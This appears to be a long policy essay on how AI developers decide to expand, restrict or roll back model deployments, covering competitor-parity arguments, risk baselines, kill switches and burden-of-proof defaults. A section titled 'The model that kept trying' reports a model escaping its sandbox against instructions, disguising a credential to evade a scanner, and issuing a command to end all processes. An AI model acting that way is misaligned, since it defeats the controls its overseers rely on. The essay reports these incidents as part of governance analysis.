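If even the threshold is too sensitive to publish, the developer can prove later that it didn't change the threshold. Before testing starts, it gives an auditor a sealed copy of the document that sets the threshold, or publishes the document's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a word. It reveals the original after the release. This takes almost no effort, but it shows only that the threshold stayed the same, not that it was a good one.

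### Published criteria with recorded departures

A middle course between a rigid rule and free judgement is to let the developer depart from its published criteria but require it to record its reasons. California does something similar on a small scale by requiring a manufacturer to justify leaving out any element of its safety case that it considers inapplicable.

Setting criteria in advance and recording any departures suits stage decisions better than relying entirely on fixed rules or on judgement. The developer can respond to something nobody foresaw, but can't pretend afterwards that the criterion had been met. Over time, the records can also reveal patterns that no single announcement would, such as a company missing its monitoring threshold in four of its last five expansions. Repeated overrides also show the company that a criterion is either wrong or being ignored.

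The reasons given for an exception may be empty. British listed companies have had to comply with a governance code or explain why they haven't since the 1990s, and investors have long complained of boilerplate explanations. An explanation only has an effect if somebody can reject it, which is why the model rule above requires the safety committee to agree to an exception, not just read about it. Requiring the record to state how far the model missed the threshold also helps, because it is hard to answer that with boilerplate.

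Publication rewards weak criteria, because a developer with strict thresholds will record embarrassing departures that one with lenient thresholds avoids. Journalists would probably criticise the stricter developer. Outsiders can correct for this only if developers measure the same things in comparable ways, and at present they mostly don't. Until they do, an assessor or regulator should judge the thresholds themselves before counting the departures.

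The developer should also have less freedom to depart from a criterion when the decision is harder to reverse. For a hosted model, an exception that expires after 30 days is tolerable, because the developer can return users to the earlier stage if its reasons prove wrong. An exception for publishing weights can't expire, because published weights can't be recalled, so the developer should withhold them unless it meets its published criterion.

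## Competitor parity and marginal risk as reasons to expand

A developer that misses one of its own criteria may still make a competitor parity argument for expanding a deployment. The argument is that rivals already offer something similar, so one more model would help attackers very little, while holding it back would deprive defenders of some benefit. Anthropic used a version of this argument in June, when it answered the directive against Fable 5 by showing that eight other models could reproduce the exploit at issue. Whether the argument works depends on the marginal risk of the release.

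### Compared with what?

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer goes ahead minus the expected harm if it does not. The hard part of estimating it is working out what would happen without the release.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk. Suppose a certain kind of attack would cause 100 units of harm a year without any AI, 150 with today's public models, 190 with the models that rivals will probably release in six months, and 200 with the new model. The new model's marginal risk is then 100 units a year compared with no AI, 50 compared with today's models, and 10 compared with rivals' expected models. A critic of the release could cite 100 and the product team 10, and both calculations would be correct.

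Today's public models are the right starting point for a stage decision because they are what attackers will have if the developer waits. The forecast about rivals mostly affects how long the difference lasts. If rivals catch up in six months, waiting until then prevents half a year of the 50-unit difference, or 25 units, which the figure of 10 leaves out.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of models with published weights. An analyst names a specific threat, then works out how much of that risk exists without open models and how well current defences handle it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers applied the framework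 to earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to say how large the marginal risk was.

The same steps work for an expansion if the current deployment stage is the baseline. The questions about defences matter a good deal, since a model that writes better phishing emails, for example, adds less risk to a company whose staff log in with hardware keys. A lack of evidence for marginal risk doesn't show that the risk is small, so someone still has to decide who bears the burden of proof.

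Developers already use several baselines, sometimes more than one in the same document. The table draws on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* for OpenAI and Google, on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and on the frameworks of Meta and DeepSeek.

| Developer | Question | Baseline | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Does the model help novices make known biological or chemical weapons? | Tools available in 2021 | No |
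| Google | Does the model add to the expected harm from such weapons? | A world without generative AI | No |
| Anthropic | Can the model replace rare experts in developing new weapons? | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | No |
| Meta | Which catastrophic outcomes does the framework cover? | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Slowly |
| Meta | How much does the model help people in an experiment? | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | Yes |
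| DeepSeek | How strict a review must come before publishing the weights? | The strongest open-weight model in its comparison set | Yes |

Meta's two baselines can give opposite impressions of the same model. If existing AI models already make an attack much easier, the new model may appear to add almost nothing in an experiment where the control group uses them, even though it makes the attack much easier than it would be without AI.

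### What the policies allow

In its summary of version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

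Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after OpenAI published it. Still, the duty to acknowledge an adjustment is a strength, because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had used the clause. OpenAI appears to have made no such acknowledgement, so it probably has not invoked the clause. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to severe risks, but the rewrite that began in August may remove the clause.

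Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the added risk "attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to act.

The February 2026 revision went further and dropped Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what other developers do. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

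Since the February version, Anthropic has included an appendix on competitors that describes two situations in which it will delay. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then delay until it matches or exceeds those competitors' safety.

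Neither situation covers what is probably the most likely case, where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and under its policy it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases, but neither statement commits it to pausing. Because the promise to delay requires clear evidence, it also doesn't apply if Anthropic doesn't know how far ahead it is.

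The appendix has little to do with most expansions. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that accompanies a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly explains. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it could give more security firms access to Mythos without triggering either promise.

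The policy's rule on who approves a marginal-risk argument is stronger. Anthropic defines this as an argument that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report that contains it. This gives the Trust a veto that it doesn't have over ordinary releases. If Anthropic also judges the industry's absolute risk to be high, the report must compare the company's models and safeguards with those of competitors, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. However, Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so an expansion can easily happen between two of them.

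Anthropic wrote that, as of July 2026, the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen". It also appears not to have formally relied on the competitor provisions. Its defence of Fable shows that a company can make the parity argument without invoking any clause.

The revision divided people who follow the policy closely. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that earlier versions had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that a conditional promise could have been written as one from the start, and called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". The commenter's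 argument is stronger, because a company has to amend an unconditional promise in public to escape it, while a conditional promise can lapse because of an internal judgement about a rival.

In 2025, Google changed its policy to let the company cite a model's marginal risk relative to competitors when justifying a deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), an update of the study that scored twelve frameworks, found this provision in version 3.0 of the policy. Version 2.0 did not have it. Google has since moved to version 3.1.

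Meta has no clause that lowers its safeguards because of a rival, and in April 2026 it removed most uses of a phrase that had a similar effect. Its thresholds used to depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A second model with the same dangerous skill could arguably stay below them, because it would not be unique. The main test is now whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, which can be true even if a rival model is just as dangerous. Part of the definition of a critical risk still uses the older phrase.

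The EU's Code of Practice uses comparison more narrowly. A developer can skip independent outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and have no known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk. The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, which is difficult with a rival's closed model. This provision reduces testing, but it doesn't allow a developer to take an otherwise unacceptable risk on the grounds that another developer has taken it.

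### Ten per cent at a time

Suppose every developer follows the same rule, under which a new model may be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. If accepted risk starts at 100 and each developer uses the full allowance, five releases raise it to 110, 121, 133, 146 and 161:

100 × 1.1^5 ≈ 161

Accepted risk has risen by 61%, although nobody broke the rule and each developer could truthfully call its own step small. After eight releases it has more than doubled. Five companies that each release two models a year would raise it to about 2.6 times the original level within twelve months.

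Under this rule, a careless release also raises the baseline for everyone, and careful releases don't lower it. Measurement errors make this worse. If five models are equally risky but testers misjudge each one slightly, the one that looks riskiest will usually be one they overestimated, and the next developer may add 10% to that inflated figure.

OpenAI's clause partly prevents this because the company must stay more protective than the rival it is responding to, but its requirements could still fall to just above those of the least careful developer. The condition that an adjustment not "meaningfully" increase overall risk offers less protection, since a company could honestly decide five times in a row that a 10% increase is not meaningful.

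This problem is more permanent under DeepSeek's policy because nobody can recall published weights. Once DeepSeek or anyone else publishes a riskier open-weight model, that model can join the comparison set and permanently raise the risk baseline, so the next model like it may qualify for the ordinary review.

Stelling and colleagues raise the same concern about relative standards in general, because a company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for others. They also cite the Frontier Model Forum's objection that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both points are right. A fixed standard that only one company follows may set that company back a lot while reducing total risk very little.

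### How long a lead lasts

The parity argument is weaker when a developer has a long lead. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. With the 50-unit difference from the earlier example and a lead of that length, holding a model back would prevent 17 to 29 units of harm before an open model caught up.

The lag between the largest companies can be shorter. In May, AISI reported results for both Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Anthropic had launched Glasswing only in April. Two models can still perform differently on the same kind of test, as Astra and its predecessor did on AISI's hardest network.

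A lead on average tasks may be a poor guide to the lead on the tasks that matter most. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched the first Mythos between August and November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many rivals would catch up no earlier than December. The forecasts cover different groups of developers, but the later date may also reflect Mythos's unusual strength in cyber work.

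A lead of a few months gives defenders little time to patch thousands of flaws, but it is much longer than most delays a developer might consider. If a company with a four-month lead waits two more weeks to finish testing a classifier, no rival will supply the same capability in the meantime. In assessing the marginal risk of releasing earlier, the company should count the full difference between its model and today's public models, because attackers wouldn't otherwise have the capability during those two weeks.

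An open-weight model changes the baseline more than a hosted one does. Once an open-weight model matches older hosted models, attackers can run it without its safeguards, so restricting those hosted models achieves much less. A rival's model that only vetted partners can use barely changes the public baseline. Mythos's existence in April, for example, was no reason for another company to offer the same capabilities to everyone.

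### When matching a rival makes sense

Suppose a less careful company already sells a model that finds software flaws as well as a careful developer's new model does, but with weaker safeguards. An attacker whom the developer turns away can sign up with the rival within minutes. A hospital may not be able to, because its lawyers have not approved the rival or its patients' data cannot leave the country. Withholding the new model would then stop almost no attacks, leave some flaws unpatched, and send customers and money to the less careful company. The parity argument is good in this situation, and a policy that ignored it would do harm.

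Trusted access weakens the argument, since a developer can give many defenders access to the model without opening it to the public. The argument still applies in part, because vetting misses many of the small organisations that need help most.

A bigger problem is that a new model can be exactly as safe as the existing ones and still add a good deal of risk, because another supplier increases total misuse. An attacker whom one company bans can move to another, and competition lowers prices for attackers as well as everyone else. Safeguards also become easier to get around. If models each refuse a harmful request 90% of the time and their failures are independent, an attacker who tries two of them succeeds 19% of the time instead of 10%, and one who tries five succeeds 41% of the time.

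Parity also depends on ease of use. An open-weight model that needs expensive hardware and a skilled operator is a poor substitute for an app with a polished agent that works on the first day. Anthropic's test of the Fable exploit did not measure whether a beginner could have reached the same result as quickly with one of the other models. If the new product lets ten times as many people use the capability, it is not equivalent to existing models for the purpose of judging marginal risk.

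Failures may not be independent either, because developers use overlapping training data and similar methods. If the same jailbreak works on every model, adding a model gives attackers fewer new openings than the calculation above suggests, but a single discovery defeats every model's safeguards. Similarly, a prompt injection that works on several companies' agents could affect organisations that had spread their work across suppliers to avoid simultaneous failures.

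The parity argument also rewards whoever releases first. The first release changes the baseline, and other developers can then cite it to justify their own releases. If they were holding back only because nobody else had released, the first developer's decision caused some of the harm it called inevitable. A proper estimate of marginal risk includes competitors' reactions. Anthropic's promise to wait has a related weakness, because a competitor could end the wait by convincing Anthropic that it had a comparable model, whether or not it did.

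A developer that cites competitor parity as a reason to expand should have to name the rival model and show that the same users can already get it, with comparable tools and at a comparable price. Someone outside the company should test both models in the same way. The estimate of marginal risk should cover the total harm after the expansion, not just the harm per user, and should account for easier access and rivals' likely responses.

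### Keeping the baseline from drifting

One remedy is to measure every model released in 2027 against the tools the public had on 1 January, so that any risk added by the year's first four releases still counts when developers assess the fifth. OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools goes further, but it becomes harder to use each year because researchers who want a control group without modern AI need people who can still work with only 2021 tools. A more practical option would be for an outside body to reset the baseline every year or two, with a published record of the total increase in risk since the start.

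An absolute ceiling limits total risk. If accepted risk starts at 100 and the ceiling is 130, the first two releases in the earlier example pass at 110 and 121, and the third fails at 133. The developer would have to improve its safeguards before releasing the third model, even if that model added little risk over the previous one. It is difficult, however, to measure risk well enough to know where the ceiling is. A rival may also ignore the ceiling, leaving the careful developer with the problem that led Anthropic to change its policy. It would make sense to allow an exception only if a body outside the company agrees that holding back would do more harm than good.

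The remaining option is a coordinated hold, in which several developers agree to wait until each meets the same condition. OpenAI has moved towards this idea. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company called for international standards in September, partly to solve collective action problems. A later post by Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company proposed agreed thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, reports that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how a developer would pass.

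The proposal is about building more capable models, but developers could use the same method before they expand access to existing ones. They would need a way to check one another's claims, probably through an assessor they all accept. Competitors that agree to delay products may break antitrust law, so a government would have to order or authorize the delay.

A short hold may not need every developer to join. If AISI's estimate is right, the leading companies could wait three months for better safeguards without open-weight models catching up on cyber tasks. An eight-month hold would also need open-weight developers to join.

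## Narrowing or reversing an expansion

A hold stops a deployment from growing but does not reverse an earlier expansion. A developer that expanded too early, whether to match a rival or because it misread its own tests, has to return to a narrower stage. Developers should therefore require more evidence before an expansion that they could reverse only slowly or partially.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one more month of testing would settle whether an expansion is safe. If it is safe, skipping the month gains 100 units of benefit. If it is unsafe, it does 50 units of harm a day until someone reverses it. Skipping the month is worthwhile on average only if the chance that the expansion is unsafe is below

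100 / (100 + total harm)

If the developer notices the problem and reverses the expansion within four days, the total harm is 200 units, and the developer can accept up to a 1 in 3 chance of the problem occurring. If nobody can reverse the expansion and the harm continues for two years, the total is 36,500 units, and the acceptable chance falls to 1 in 366.

If the developer discovers misuse only after 90 days, the total is 4,500 units and the acceptable chance is 1 in 46, however quickly it can then roll back the expansion. The ability to roll back is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence about faults that show up quickly, such as an agent deleting files. It is a poor reason when misuse is easy to hide, and it does not justify weaker evidence when a single day's use could cause a catastrophe.

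### From trigger to return

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was probably the first full account of how a developer could restrict a frontier model after release. Its corrections include blocking users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of prompts a customer may send per hour, which makes automated agents practical for the first time, and then has to undo the increase.

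The trigger is a news report that agents built on the model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. A developer shouldn't have to rely on journalists, so *Deployment Corrections* recommends setting triggers in advance, such as evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. Staff also need permission to act on alarming events that no trigger covers.

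Next, someone needs the authority to act. In the example, the manager of the security operations centre takes the matter to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. In another hypothetical case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests in the middle of the night, when the executives are asleep, so the leader of the security team shuts it down, as the company's written plan allows.

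The first case is technically simple because the company only has to restore the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. Stopping an agent can be harder. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised in August 2026 that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the computers running their models, according to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*.

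The company then tells its customers, starting with those for whom an interruption would be dangerous. They should already have a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Meanwhile investigators look for the root cause and ask why the company's earlier risk assessment missed it.

The last step is to decide whether to restore access. In the example, this takes several months, during which the company identifies the attackers and adds restrictions and tracking. O'Brien and his co-authors want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. If no fix is good enough, the company should retire the model.

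Developers have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. In the same survey, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind.

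OpenAI added time limits in August 2026. Its monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity in a training run or evaluation. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. If Control Room fails, the model's output is halted.

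Under these rules, a job could continue for about an hour after a monitor detected a problem. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code keeps running even after Control Room cuts off the model, so anything the code has already started may continue. OpenAI introduced both measures for its research and training systems, so they don't set a time limit for stopping a model the public is using.

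METR (2025) describes the halting conditions in most companies' safety frameworks as commitments to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. These conditions don't clearly cover a model whose safeguards seemed adequate at release and failed later.

### What a rollback can't undo

| Expansion | How the developer reverses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| More users of a hosted model | Closes access or restores an older model, usually within hours or a day | Advice that people have followed, and flaws that attackers have found |
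| New tools or fewer safeguards | Changes the settings back | Emails sent, payments made and records altered |
| Use inside customers' products | Cuts access, and the products may stop working | Disrupted services, refunds and lost customers |
| Published weights | Can't | Every downloaded copy |

Hosted access is the easiest to reverse. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 the same evening it received the Commerce Department's letter. But if a developer has already retired the previous model, its customers may have no model to use.

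Reversing an expansion becomes more disruptive as customers come to depend on the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a sudden shutdown could disrupt customers' workflows "overnight". In some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. Cutting off a three-day-old integration causes little disruption, but after a year the customer may have let go the people who used to do the work. The first weeks after an expansion are therefore the best time to look hard for problems. A developer could also delay long-term contracts until after those weeks.

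If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. Somebody has to check whether the money has moved and, if it has, try to get it back. A rollback plan for an agent therefore needs a record of what the agent did as well as a way to stop it.

O'Brien and his co-authors excluded models with published weights from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable. The evidence a developer has when it publishes the weights therefore has to justify the release for as long as people use the copies.

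### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI decided to release it, which it later called "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

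By Sunday, after two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults. Altman announced on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In its own account, OpenAI didn't say who approved the launch despite the testers' doubts or who ordered the rollback.

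This rollback was about as easy as they get, since the old version still worked and customers had only a few days to get used to the new one. Even so, it took five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, and 500 million people used the service every week. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that the model had even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Restoring the old version did not help people who had already acted on the new model's encouragement.

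The narrow stage gave no warning because OpenAI had measured whether a small group of users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, so the decision to roll back rested on judgement. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to block a launch over bad behaviour even if users seemed happy. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

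### The model that kept trying

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Staff told it to post the results of one task only to Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. In another case it disguised a login credential to get past a scanner that had blocked it. Earlier models usually gave up when they met such barriers.

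OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* on 20 July 2026. OpenAI didn't date the pause or name the people who ordered and ended it.

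OpenAI took sensible steps in a sensible order, but the replay was weak evidence for restoring access. Safeguards built in response to particular failures should do well against those failures, and a small set of replays can't show much about new ones. The grading is also debatable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which had no effect because it timed out. The incident is minor only if it is graded by its outcome rather than by what the model attempted.

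OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the model's method and used it. Six later record-setting entries credited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Nobody was harmed, but a stolen password or a working exploit could have spread the same way.

After another pause, in September, OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October, but this time without internet access. It said it would keep them offline until it had adequate safeguards. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had AI agents search its training environments for weaknesses, and that they found some in almost every service that still had an outside connection. A partial return like this lets work continue while the developer fixes the part that failed.

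### Many may stop, few may restart

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would force developers to throttle, suspend or shut down systems at risk of causing catastrophic damage. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that it remains unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

Other industries often let many people stop a process but few restart it. Any operator on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause production. In a drug trial, a concern from either the company or its data monitoring committee can lead to a pause, but regulators review any recommendation to resume. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its COVID-19 vaccine trials.

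A calculation with invented numbers shows why this asymmetry makes sense. Suppose ten people watch a deployment, and each has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault in time. If only one of them may stop the model, the chance of a timely stop is 30%. If any of them may, it is 97%. Now suppose each has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that a fix works. If any one of them may restart the model, the chance that somebody restarts it with a broken fix is 65%, because the most optimistic person decides. If three named people must all agree, it is 0.1%. (People who read the same dashboard make the same mistakes, so the real differences would be smaller.)

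Letting any one of ten people stop the model also causes more false alarms. If each person has a 2% chance per month of stopping a safe model, there will be a false stop in 18% of months, or about two a year. Requiring two people to agree would cut this to 1.6% of months and still catch 85% of real faults. But finding a second person takes time, which matters most when the harm is spreading fast.

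It would make sense to let one person pause the model and have a duty officer outside the product team check the alarm within the hour. Service would resume as soon as the officer showed the alarm was false. OpenAI's August rule instead lets the run continue while staff check. That is reasonable if another half hour of activity can do little damage, but not if the model may be attacking somebody else's systems.

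Deployment also needs to resume quickly after a false alarm because an engineer who suspected a problem would hesitate to stop a model if every stop led to weeks of committee meetings. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid pausing. Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). A developer can reduce the pressure to keep a model running by protecting staff who stop it in good faith. It can also exempt safety stops from the uptime guarantees in its contracts, as O'Brien and his co-authors suggest.

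Another weakness of automatic stops is that outsiders can set them off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. A stranger would struggle to fool a refinery's sensors but could easily fake some signals from an AI service. In the hypothetical case of the hijacked requests, the service automatically shuts down for most users when they mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. An attacker with enough accounts could trigger that shutdown on purpose and deprive defenders of the model during an attack. An automatic trigger based on user reports should therefore do something limited, such as suspending one tool, and call a person.

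Once the developer has confirmed a fault, restoring access should meet the same criteria as any other expansion, with added proof that the fix works. The person who approves it shouldn't be the one who built the fix or the one who needs the product back. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies set up both a team and an oversight board for models they use internally. The team could have the power to pause a model, with the board deciding whether to restore it.

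OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model can pause a session, but the user may then tell the model to continue if the alarm seems false. The user knows the task best and can clear a false alarm in seconds, but is also waiting for the work and may be inclined to dismiss a real alarm as false. When the monitor flags a possible attempt by the model to get around a security control, a second person should have to approve the restart.

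## Default-hold and default-expansion rules

A requirement that a second person approve a restart matters only if the model stays paused until they do. Similarly, a reviewer's power over an expansion depends on what happens to the deployment if they do nothing.

### Four defaults

Suppose the developer of the email agent from the earlier example wants to expand access from its 20,000 business users to the public on 1 March. The rule for that step could set any of four defaults.

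| Default | If nobody acts | Who must act | Who must produce evidence | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold until approved | The agent keeps its 20,000 users | The developer applies and an approver signs | The developer | The developer and the people waiting for the agent |
| Expand unless stopped | The public gets the agent on 1 March | Anyone who objects | The objector, unless the developer must file its results | People harmed before an objection succeeds |
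| Expand with an expiry date | The public gets the agent and loses it on 1 June | The developer, before 1 June | The developer, from three months of public use | People harmed before June, then customers who lose access |
| Narrow when a trigger is met | The agent returns to 20,000 users after a set number of serious alerts | Nobody to narrow access, the developer to restore it | Whoever runs the monitors, then the developer | People harmed before the alerts, then customers waiting for a fix |

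Under a default-hold rule, the developer will press a slow reviewer for a decision, because every week of silence costs it sales. Under a default-expansion rule, the developer benefits from the reviewer's silence, so nobody with money at stake will remind the reviewer that the deadline is close. DeepSeek uses default-hold for the weights of its riskier models. The EU's AI Act is closer to default-expansion, since the Commission can restrict a model but a developer doesn't need permission to release one.

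*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), contains the closest academic proposal to an expiry date. In their model, a regulator who is uncertain enough about a product's harms first limits it to a test group. After seeing the results, the regulator either approves a wide release or orders a withdrawal. Without regulation, the developer would release too widely, because it bears only part of the harm and is more optimistic about the risks than society is. Making it pay for the harm afterwards doesn't solve this, because an optimistic developer expects to owe little.

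A reviewer will be tempted to renew access on weak evidence if the alternative is cutting off a million people on 1 June who have come to depend on the agent over the previous three months.

A trigger works only for harm that somebody detects, so it should supplement another default, not replace it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployment licence that combines a hold with a trigger, because a developer needs the licence to deploy and loses it if they stop meeting the standards.

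### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers divide the burden of proof into the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, and the burden of persuasion. In *A logical analysis of burdens of proof*, Prakken and Sartor define the burden of persuasion as falling on the party that loses if the evidence is balanced.

This distinction decided the U.S. Supreme Court case *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, had claimed benefits for black lung disease. An administrative judge found the two sides' evidence equally convincing on key issues and ruled for him, because the Labor Department resolved ties in favour of claimants. The Supreme Court rejected that practice because federal law puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order, so the award could not stand even though the evidence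 had not changed.

The two burdens can fall on different parties. In some American jurisdictions, a defendant who claims self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it, according to vLex's *§ 4.05 Key Points*.

A rule for expansions can also separate the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. Suppose a developer must give a reviewer all its test results two weeks before 1 March, and the expansion goes ahead unless the reviewer shows that it is too risky. The developer bears the burden of production and the reviewer bears the burden of persuasion. If the rule instead keeps the agent with its business users unless the developer shows that the risk is acceptable, the burden of persuasion moves to the developer, who must still submit the same results. The burden of production can also move alone. If a government laboratory ran the tests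 under a default-hold rule, the developer would still bear the burden of persuasion, and unclear results would keep the expansion from going ahead.

When Google was unsure about Argon's capabilities, it made the more cautious assumption, as other developers had done before. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI applied its safeguards for "High" capability to ChatGPT Agent in 2025 without "definitive evidence" that they were necessary. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached a threshold.

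### The break-even probability

How persuasive the evidence has to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that an expansion is unsafe, H the net harm if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. (This p is the chance that the whole decision is a mistake, not the rate of harmful events per session used in the rule of three.) Expanding is worthwhile on average when

pH < (1 − p)B

Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + H) < B, so the break-even probability is

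p = B / (B + H)

The earlier calculation about skipping a month of testing applied this rule. With B = 1 and H = 200, the break-even p is 1/201, or about 0.5%. If a quick rollback limits H to 20, the break-even p rises to 1/21, or about 4.8%. A benefit ten times larger would have the same effect, because the break-even p depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

With H at 200, an objector should therefore only have to show that p is above 0.5%, not that the expansion is probably unsafe. An expansion with a p of 40% is probably safe, but it does about 79 units of damage on average. Likewise, a developer under a default-hold rule should only have to show that p is below 0.5%, not that nothing can go wrong.

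Often neither the developer nor the reviewer can prove their case, so the default determines the outcome. Suppose the tests are consistent with any p from 0.2% to 2%. The developer can't show that p is below 0.5%, so under a default-hold rule the agent's deployment stays as it is. The reviewer can't show that p is above 0.5%, so under a default-expansion rule the agent is released to the public.

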